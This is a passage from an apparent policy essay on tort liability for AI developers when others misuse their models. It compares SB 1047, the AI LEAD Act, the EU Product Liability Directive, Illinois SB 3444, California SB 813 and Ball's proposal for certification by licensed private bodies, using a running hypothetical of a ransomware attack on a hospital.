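California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, nearly made this approach law for the most serious misuse. The final version would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of causing or "materially enabling" critical harms, including mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. These factors would not have been conclusive. Only the state's attorney general could have sued under the bill, so the hospital would have needed an ordinary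 tort claim. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let victims sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care in designing a system, and the bill defines design to include testing and auditing. A court could infer a defect from an incident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, a rule similar to the malfunction doctrine. A system that broke a safety statute or regulation would count as defective. Compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour, but a court could still find a defect. The bill gives private red-team results no special status.

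Another clause makes a developer strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if the developer took "all possible care". It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Test results would still matter, but as evidence of whether the system was defective.

The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the hospital might be able to recover its losses from nine days of cancelled operations. But the bill's list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, and omits companies. That may be a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere refers to harm to businesses. As written, the dead patient's family would have a clearer right to sue than the hospital.

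Senator Blackburn's draft would add a duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, according to a law firm's January summary that Ramakrishnan quotes. That duty would do little for the hospital, which was not a user. The hospital would have to rely on the negligence and strict liability claims that the draft would also allow.

### The European Union and England

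The EU has chosen product liability, with rules that discourage secrecy. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. Only individuals can claim, so the patient's family could sue but the hospital could not.

Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant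 has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Developers may rebut any of these presumptions.

A European developer would therefore have good reason to hand over its red-team reports when a court asks for them. The reports might also help the developer, because a producer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may, however, remove that defence.

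The Directive is less helpful on deliberate misuse. A third party's act does not reduce the producer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage, so the criminal's involvement would not by itself excuse the developer. But the family would first have to show that the model was defective. The Directive's preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving predictably. Writing ransomware is very different from these examples, so the family would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse the request despite the criminal's story.

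English law relies more on negligence. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on English private law, consulted on a draft statement on AI harms. In its view, an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, but courts can apply existing principles, including negligence, to the people and companies responsible. Those principles offer limited help to victims of misuse. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords refused to hold the owner of an empty cinema liable when a fire started there by vandals spread to neighbouring buildings. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant had control over the wrongdoer, and a developer's power to suspend an account might support an argument that it had such control.

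### Whether juries can set the standard

The main objection to negligence is that juries would set safety standards one case at a time and nobody could predict the result. Juries usually give verdicts without reasons, so if one found the hospital's developer careless, other companies would not know whether the developer should have hired a second red team, watched accounts more closely or kept the model off the market. Another jury might reach the opposite conclusion on the same facts. Jurors also know which trick the criminal used, so it can look more obvious to them than it did to the testers.

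The law might also develop too slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and parties settle most viable claims before then. A verdict about a model released in 2026 might come when nobody uses that model or its safeguards any more.

Supporters reply that courts already make such judgements about cars, medicines and industrial machinery, and have made them about new technology before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few owners yet supplied them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award against a drug company even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's warning label. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a court can judge each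 new precaution after the event, while a regulator has to update its rules in advance. They also think companies would find many separate courts harder to capture than one agency.

These are good reasons to think courts can handle technical evidence, but they don't make outcomes predictable. In car cases, courts can draw on federal standards, decades of crash data and plenty of engineers willing to testify. There is much less evidence about misuse of AI, and Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to have trouble finding expert witnesses because so many specialists have ties to the developers. With a list of factors like the one in SB 1047, companies would at least know what a jury will consider.

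For now, the greater uncertainty in misuse cases is whether they will reach a jury. A legislature could settle the question of duty by declaring that developers owe reasonable care to the victims of foreseeable misuse, while still leaving juries to decide how much weight to give a red-team report.

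## The case for little or no developer liability for misuse

OpenAI's argument in Florida, that a company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, reflects a wider view that the person who misuses a general-purpose tool should be liable, rather than its maker. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, applied that view to SB 1047 in April 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that the creator of a model cannot rule out harmful uses, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. He expected that if creators were liable for such uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would build these tools. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

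Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued against the same bill using the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He thought regulators should set rules for the finished product, because a motor on its own is neither safe nor unsafe.

Rules for finished products would do little to help the hospital. The criminal used a general-purpose model, and the only rules he broke were criminal laws he had already decided to ignore. Dean Ball, who shares much of Howard's distrust of lawsuits, accepts this point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he writes, the police would have to pursue every case while the developer had little or no obligation to prevent the next one. He calls it unjust to put the whole burden on law enforcement,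 and therefore on taxpayers.

### The platform analogy

Ball nevertheless opposes tort liability for misuse, because he regards AI as a platform technology that much other activity depends on. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. An electricity company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball would treat AI developers the same way. He thinks a company could and probably should be liable if a model escaped from the company's own test and began defrauding strangers. But if a customer used the model for fraud, the victims would have no tort claim against a developer that had joined his certification scheme.

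Ball's main reason is that platforms have too many uses. Taken to the limit, making their providers pay for misuse would mean charging them for the harms of civilisation itself, which no firm could afford. The legal test of foreseeability makes the problem worse. A railway company can foresee a fairly short list of misuses, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to name a harm that the developer of a human-level AI could not have foreseen. Ball imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He argues that if the spring's owner were liable for everything the drinkers did afterwards, nobody would stay in that business for long.

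Ball also objects on practical grounds that victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. The AI agent Manus, for instance, came from a Chinese start-up and ran on models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects that a person injured through its use would have sued Anthropic, however little it had contributed to the harm. He adds that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months in their competition with China.

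The analogy is weaker than it looks, partly because, as Ball himself says, American governments regulate telephone and electricity companies heavily. He attributes their protection from lawsuits to a judgement that statutes and regulators deal with such wide-ranging harms better than courts do. That reasoning supports replacing tort liability with regulation, but not simply removing it. It is also why he would protect only developers that accept certification by a licensed private body.

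Developers also have much more control over misuse. A telephone company generally has to connect any customer's call and does not listen to it, an electricity company sees little more than how much power a house consumes, and the owner of Ball's spring never sees the water again after selling it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers processes the words of every request. It can train the model to refuse and can close an account, as OpenAI did months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Ball himself lists resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility.

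A model can also contribute far more to a crime than a telephone line, which only carries the fraudster's own words. In the hospital case, the model wrote the ransomware.

Liability need not be unlimited just because misuse is foreseeable. Courts already hold that car dealers have no duty to check licences, although anyone can foresee bad driving. They could similarly protect developers when a request looks ordinary, such as one for a programming lesson, without protecting a company that ignored warnings from its own monitoring. The platform analogy is therefore much more persuasive for a programming lesson than for a weekend of help with ransomware.

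### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its weights is more like the owner of the spring. It often cannot monitor the model's use, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. Ball therefore thinks any form of liability would in practice be strict liability for open-weight models. A closed model can always have stronger protections, so a plaintiff can always argue that a careful developer would have kept the weights private.

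Under the AI LEAD Act's test of a reasonable alternative design, the obvious alternative to an open-weight model is the same model hosted on the developer's own servers, with filters and account monitoring. If courts always accepted that alternative as reasonable, nobody could publish a capable model's weights without risking liability, however carefully they had tested it.

This would be a real loss, since open models let smaller companies compete and let outside scientists study them. But a court would not have to accept the answer every time. The alternative must be reasonable, and in a negligence case the judge or jury can count the benefits of publication in the developer's favour. Strict liability does not allow this, so the open-weight objection is much stronger against the Future of Life Institute's bill than against ordinary negligence.

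Liability would burden open-weight developers most because they cannot stop misuse or withdraw a model once it is public, yet Arnold gave much the same reason for holding them strictly liable. The disagreement is about whether the benefits of a particular release exceed its risks. In April 2025, Ball thought they probably did for the most capable open models of the time, but added that this could change. A permanent exemption for open weights would leave no way to respond if it did.

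### The RISE Act

Two bills would give developers more protection than the common law does, provided the developers publish certain documents. The narrower one, Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (the RISE Act), would make a developer immune from civil suits over errors that its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client (U.S. Senate, 2025). The professional must hold a licence, owe the client a duty of care and exercise independent judgement.

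The developer would have to meet several conditions:

- Before release, it must publish a model card at least as rigorous as those of its competitors.
- It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that set the product's intended behaviour. These include hidden system prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rate the model's answers.
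- It may black out only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and must explain each redaction in writing.
- It must give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.
- It must update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the delay causes.

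The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. If a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumour, and the developer had met the conditions for immunity, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. This division of responsibility is defensible because the radiologist has been told about the model's weaknesses and can check its answer against the scan.

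This reasoning does not extend to misuse. The hospital's attacker had no licence and no client, and the ransomware worked exactly as he wanted, so it was not an "error" in any ordinary sense. The RISE Act expressly preserves state-law claims over conduct outside professional use, so it would not block the hospital's suit. Congress did not enact the bill by its proposed starting date of 1 December 2025.

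### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444 is much closer to a general immunity for misuse, though it applies only to disasters. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a critical harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and a frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" it. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. A weapon that killed 20 people would therefore not count unless serious injuries or property damage brought the harm up to the threshold, although Tech Newsday's summary lists weapons as a separate kind of critical harm.

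An attack on hospitals would therefore not fall within the bill just because many people died. If the attacker worked with the model all weekend, there was plenty of human intervention, so the developer would face ordinary negligence law even if 100 patients died. If he gave an AI agent one instruction and left it to run, the developer could argue that the immunity applied. The developer could also argue for broader immunity, because the bill covers conduct that would amount to aiding and abetting a crime, which normally means that somebody else committed it, and does not specify whose intervention counts.

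The bill would protect only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. This is odd for anyone who shares Howard's worry that liability favours big businesses, because the largest developers would be immune from liability for the worst disasters, while a small company whose cheaper model contributed to the same disaster would not.

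The immunity excludes harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must have followed the protocol before releasing the model. The protocol need only summarise matters such as testing procedures, risk thresholds and cybersecurity at a high level. It must also describe how the developer will watch for critical harm after release, but read literally, the bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol only "prior to the release". On that reading, a company could promise to monitor accounts, fail to do so, and keep its immunity unless the failure was reckless. A company could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated.

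Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act is a safe harbour for systems that have passed red-teaming, because both rely on the developer's own reports and neither requires anyone to find that the system is adequate. SB 3444 requires a company to disclose "whether and how" it uses outside testers, so a company that uses none could comply by saying so. Suppose a developer's own staff get useful advice on growing a pathogen from its model in 30 of 100 attempts. The company adds a filter, publishes a summary of the results and the fix, and releases the model without checking that the filter works. A red-team safe harbour with any reasonable pass mark would not protect the company until somebody had retested the model. SB 3444 would make it immune unless the victims could prove recklessness, which roughly means that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless.

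The bill does let a developer qualify in a way that involves outside evaluation, by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models. But the developer would not need the agency's approval and would qualify whatever the agency found.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Drexel law professor Anat Lior says that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that the bill sets the bar very low. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

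### How SB 3444 lost its main supporter

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026, and its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favour. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), she argued against a patchwork of state rules that "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety". That is a reason for states to adopt similar safety requirements, but it does not explain why victims of a disaster should lose their right to sue.

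Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* that the company offered to work with the sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, on changes that would combine transparency with real accountability. Anthropic also testified for a rival bill that required independent audits.

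Opponents cited a poll by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that also supported the rival bill. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, did not mention that the immunity would exclude recklessness or apply only to very large harms. The result is good evidence that immunity is unpopular as a general idea, but weaker evidence of what voters would think of a conditional version.

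By April, Cunningham was saying that the final bill was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability. OpenAI abandoned that provision in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer said that the company did not support the safe harbour and that some people had mistaken its silence for an endorsement. Cunningham, however, had described the whole bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company then endorsed the rival bill, by then numbered SB 315.

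The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the day of the bill's last deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

### Federal proposals to bar state liability

Congress could protect developers from misuse claims in every state at once by overriding state law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, proposes something close to this. It recommends that Congress stop states from "penaliz[ing]" developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. Unlike the RISE Act and SB 3444, it does not make the protection conditional on testing or on publishing anything.

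Whether this would stop the hospital's suit depends on what "penalize" means. If it covers only fines and other punishments, the hospital could still claim compensation. If it includes damages, the suit could be blocked, but the framework also recommends that states keep the power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers. Negligence law is one of these, since it applies to car dealers as much as to AI companies. A state statute written specifically for AI misuse, like the Future of Life Institute's bill, would be far more vulnerable to being blocked.

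As the law firm Proskauer interprets it, the recommendation would break the chain of liability between developers and the people who misuse their models, without giving developers full immunity. The firm compares this effect to that of Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers model-generated text, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that the White House's approach would avoid the question.

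The framework also recommends relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than creating any new federal body to make rules for AI. Developers would therefore get much of a telephone company's protection from lawsuits without a regulator of their own, a combination that Ball's analogy does not support.

The recommendations have no legal force, and Congress has moved away from them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left generally applicable law in place, so negligence suits over misuse would still have been possible. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws survive as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President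 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies.

The politics have also become less favourable to immunity. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) counts this among several defeats for the industry. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. The next Congress is unlikely to pass an unconditional ban on state liability for misuse. Developers have a better chance of winning protection if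 they accept a federal duty of care or outside scrutiny in exchange.

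## The case for protecting developers certified by independent bodies

Ball's proposal is the most detailed plan for this kind of exchange. A developer would accept regular audits by a government-licensed private body, and in return victims of misuse could no longer sue the developer in tort. Ball intends the plan for the transition to advanced AI, and thinks society may later need either a broader system or a much lighter one.

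### How the scheme works

1. A legislature creates a commission. A federal one would include officials such as the director of NIST, the government's standards institute, along with members whom Congress and the President appoint.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and can show that they are independent of the industry. It doesn't write safety standards itself.
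3. Each private body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer that wants certification chooses a body and applies.
4. The body audits the developer once a year, and can withdraw the protection if the developer stops complying.
5. A certified developer has a safe harbour from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The safe harbour does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means that it fell extremely far short of reasonable care.
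6. The commission periodically audits the private bodies. It can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's breaches.

If the developer in the hospital case had been certified, the hospital would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness. Its suit would probably fail if the developer's staff had never thought to test the criminal's claim that he was checking his own company's network. But if they had watched testers use that claim to break into a network and then released the model unchanged, the hospital could argue that they were reckless.

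Ball would certify the company rather than a particular model. He points out that developers now adjust their models almost weekly, so rules that apply to particular models quickly go out of date. An audit of the whole company can also cover its internal processes and the models it hasn't released. But the hospital could then lose its claim because of an audit that ended before the version the criminal used existed.

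Ball wants the commission to license several bodies so that they compete. Competition should hold down the cost of compliance and encourage new methods, such as AI agents that monitor developers automatically. Some bodies might specialise, for example in open-weight models. Because joining is voluntary, the scheme would also compete with ordinary tort law, and Ball suggests letting developers compare the two. Their choices would show which system suits developers better, but not which one prevents more misuse, because victims have no say in which system a developer chooses.

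### What the safe harbour leaves out

The protection would cover only misuse by others. A company would still be liable for harm from its own internal use of a model. People could also still bring ordinary claims over unsafe premises or workplace injuries.

Liability under other statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, would also remain. Read literally, this exception could be very large. For example, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for failing to build in safeguards against hacking. If Congress passed it, a certified developer might have to pay for an attack even though the safe harbour protected it from tort liability for the same attack. To preserve the exchange of certification for protection, a legislature would have to specify which statutes the safe harbour overrides.

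A safe harbour would also need to define misuse. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relied partly on its own terms of service. If any breach of such terms counted as misuse, a certified developer could extend its own immunity by forbidding more uses.

### Competition between certifiers

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the first bill to adopt such protection, warned that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients.

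Ball's answer is that a lenient certifier would put all its clients' protection at risk. In his example, Companies A and B both want certification from Private Regulator C, which is reputed to be the most lenient body on the market. C oversees Company B poorly, and B's models cause a major harm. The commission can then revoke C's licence, which also ends Company A's protection, even though A's models have harmed nobody. Ball expects both companies to foresee this and avoid C.

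Whether Company A would avoid C depends on the cost. Suppose a stricter body would cost A an extra $10 million a year in testing and delayed releases. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that C's leniency towards another client leads to a major harm, and that the commission would revoke C's licence in half of such cases. A then has a 2.5% chance each year of losing its protection through somebody else's failure, so the stricter body is worth the extra $10 million only if losing protection would cost A more than $400 million. Losing it might cost far less, because A would return to ordinary tort law, where it has a fair chance of winning, and could apply to another certifier straight away.

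The commission might also be reluctant to revoke a certifier's licence. Only a few companies build frontier models. If C had certified most of them, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Commission members appointed by politicians would face strong pressure to decide that C had made an honest mistake. Developers could predict this, and the certifier with the most clients might then look like the safest choice, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

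He admits that revocation is a crude penalty, and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But his outline gives the commission no milder one. A legislature could let it fine a lax certifier, or end Company B's protection immediately while giving Company A ninety days to find another body. Company A would have less to fear, but a moderate penalty that the commission would impose probably deters more than a severe one that it wouldn't.

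The original version of SB 813 had weaker safeguards. The state's attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify an applicant's plan, and each applicant would audit its own independence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, but a coalition of advocacy groups that the committee quoted said developers would have kept their immunity during the revocation process.

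In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues for relying on compulsory liability insurance instead, because it would put insurers' own capital behind their assessments of risk. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay claims, whereas a certifier that makes the same mistake risks its licence and future fees. This is a real advantage, but it depends on a safe harbour that leaves much of the liability in place. Under Ball's full safe harbour, which would abolish most claims for misuse, an insurer would lose little by covering a developer whose models are easy to misuse.

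### Very large harms and the softer versions

Full protection applies however large the harm. If a certified developer's model helped someone kill thousands of people, the victims' families could recover damages from the developer only by proving gross negligence, deceit or recklessness. The certificate would therefore be most valuable to the developer after a catastrophe.

Ball offers two ways to soften this. The first is a ceiling, so that the safe harbour applies only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the ceiling, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection at all. The second is to replace the safe harbour with a presumption of reasonable care for every claim. Assuming that the developer was at worst ordinarily careless, the versions would work as follows:

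| Version | Hospital attack ($20 million) | Attack causing $1 billion of property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour | No claim against the developer | No claim against the developer |
| $500 million ceiling, presumption above it | No claim | Victims can sue but must overcome the presumption |
| $500 million ceiling, no protection above it | No claim | Ordinary tort law |
| Presumption for all claims | Hospital can sue but must overcome the presumption | Victims can sue but must overcome the presumption |

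The $500 million ceiling is the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected developers only from liability for the largest disasters. The ceiling makes more sense as a response to catastrophe, but it doesn't help the hospital, whose loss falls far below it. It also applies to each incident separately, so a developer would keep its protection even if a hundred similar attacks, at $20 million each, caused $2 billion of damage.

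A ceiling also creates a practical problem. Courts normally work out the damage during a lawsuit, but here somebody would have to estimate it before the lawsuit could go ahead. Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral third party to do this. Since so much would depend on the figure, both sides would probably fight over an estimate of $490 million almost as hard as they would have fought over negligence.

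The general presumption would let the hospital take its case to court, and Ball thinks it would preserve most of the scheme's spirit. He concedes that some developers might then decline to take part. They would have good reason to decline, since a presumption that is easy to rebut gives them little protection beyond ordinary negligence law.

In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball mentions another possibility, making a company retroactively liable for harm so egregious that it led to the loss of its certificate. This would help the victims whose injuries exposed the problem. But it would also give a certifier a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a certificate, because doing so would expose its client to a potentially ruinous lawsuit.

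Ball's main defence of strong protection is that liability does little to prevent catastrophes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that such events are so costly that managers tend to avoid thinking about them instead of spending money to prevent them. A catastrophe could bankrupt most companies in any case. An auditor who asks every year about protection against bioweapons might accomplish more than the distant prospect of a lawsuit.

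If managers ignore a small risk of bankruptcy, that is a good argument for audits but a weaker one for giving up liability to get them, because removing part of the risk won't make those managers more careful. Trading liability for audits improves safety only if developers would otherwise refuse serious audits, and if the audits prevent more harm than the liability would have. The second condition is harder to meet for ordinary misuse, such as fraud or an attack on a single hospital, because those losses are small enough for a developer to take into account.

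### Victims who go unpaid

The full safe harbour would leave the hospital with only a claim against a criminal who cannot pay. The Judiciary Committee objected to immunity in general because it makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for. The state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers, Consumer Attorneys of California, added that if a certifier set inadequate standards, the people hurt as a result should not lose their rights.

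Ball would reply by comparing his proposal with the vaccine-injury scheme, under which victims receive 85% of the money, against about half in tort cases. But that scheme pays its claimants, and his paper does not propose a fund for victims of AI misuse. Without one, a hospital could recover nothing, which would leave it much worse off than if it received half of a tort award.

A compensation fund could repair the proposal, judging by Ball's figures. Suppose criminals use certified models in ten attacks a year, each causing $20 million of damage. At the efficiency Ball gives for tort law, developers would have to spend $400 million to get $200 million to the victims. A fund as efficient as the vaccine scheme could deliver the same amount for about $235 million. Developers could therefore compensate every victim in full and still save about $165 million, as long as the fund covered only losses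 they would otherwise have to pay for. They would save less, or nothing, if the fund also paid victims who would have lost in court.

How the fund raised its money would affect safety. If every certified developer paid an equal share, a careless one would pass most of the cost of its carelessness to its competitors. Charging each developer according to the misuse of its own models would give it a reason to prevent that misuse, but investigators would have to trace each attack to a model. Ball has suggested something similar for catastrophes, and thinks the nuclear industry's federally supported insurance might be a long-term template.

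### From regulatory markets to SB 813

The idea of competing private regulators came partly from Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which Ball quotes and names as one of his biggest inspirations, they proposed that governments license several private regulators in each field. Companies would have to choose one, but could compare them on cost and efficiency and switch. *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Hadfield and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman, describes a system in which governments decide what level of safety they want, and competing certifiers write and enforce the detailed rules.

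A company in Hadfield and Clark's market must buy oversight from somebody, so the government doesn't need to reward it for taking part. Ball made participation voluntary, so he had to offer developers something in return. His first proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, offered certified developers a safe harbour from all tort liability in the state adopting the scheme. His later paper limits the protection to misuse.

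SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, proposed broader protection. It would have given developers an affirmative defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage if a certifier had approved the model or application at the time of the injury. Only intentional misconduct would have defeated the defence. The Judiciary Committee imagined a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and killed a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. This criticism of the bill was fair, but it does not apply to Ball's paper, which excludes self-driving cars, covers only misuse and withdraws protection for recklessness.

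McNerney agreed to a much weaker version at the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025. The affirmative defence became a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. The hospital might have needed little more than an expert willing to testify that the developer's filters were poor. The bill had gone from near-total immunity to something close to ordinary negligence law. It then stalled when the Senate's appropriations committee held it, The Dispatch reported.

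Freedman told Axios that a new version in 2026 would change the type of legal protection. By January, the main provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption, and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". In July, amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added a clause on lawsuits over harm from AI. Under this clause, an audit of the system under one of the state's standards was "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

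The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 keeps that clause, with slightly different wording. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set requirements for independent verification organisations. No company has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

California adopted Ball's certifiers but almost none of his safe harbour. If the attack on the hospital happened there once the certification system was running, the developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with a certifier's standards.

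Some of the industry disliked even the final clause, though the plan had begun by offering developers immunity. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the law doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified" by the state. It also feared that plaintiffs would use the clause against companies without audits, and that companies would therefore feel obliged to buy them. It wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence.

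### The bills in other states

Other states have also been cautious about legal protection. In April 2026, Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law that only orders a study. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether the state should develop a verification framework and whether a licensing scheme would be feasible. The law passed by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, and Fathom (2026) celebrated it as the first to advance its model. Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot programme in which expert bodies assess AI products against standards that the state sets, according to Fathom.

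Minnesota's HF 4544, introduced on 23 March, would license verification organisations and create an advisory council (LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026)). Ohio's HB 628 comes closer to the original exchange of legal protection for verification. Citizen Portal reported that a witness told Ohio legislators a draft provision would give developers who completed verification a rebuttable presumption in court. Fathom has also supported the federal FRONTIER Act, which would license outside assessors for frontier developers.

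Ball would prefer Congress to act, partly because even a generous state law would give developers less protection than he wants. A California safe harbour, for example, would not necessarily stop an Ohio hospital from suing in Ohio under that state's law.

Supporters of verification now put more weight on its commercial value. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that companies will opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Ball had argued in his paper that a certificate might matter a great deal to developers selling to companies in regulated industries, and the witness in Ohio expected schools and healthcare buyers to prefer verified products. In 2025 the Judiciary Committee had used the same point to argue against immunity, suggesting that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward without it.

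California will test this once its verification organisations are working. Buyers may well reward a developer that protects the buyers' own data and patients, but they have less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use against strangers. Commercial demand alone may therefore not produce much testing for misuse. If few developers volunteer for such testing, legislators who want independent review will have to offer legal protection after all or make the review compulsory.

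## The case for compulsory independent review without protection from suit

Supporters of compulsory independent review want the law to make frontier AI developers open their models and safety work to outsiders, while victims keep the claims they have now. Restaurants are already in this position. They have to let the health inspector into the kitchen, and a good inspection does not stop a customer with food poisoning from suing.

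### Why lawsuits alone may not be enough

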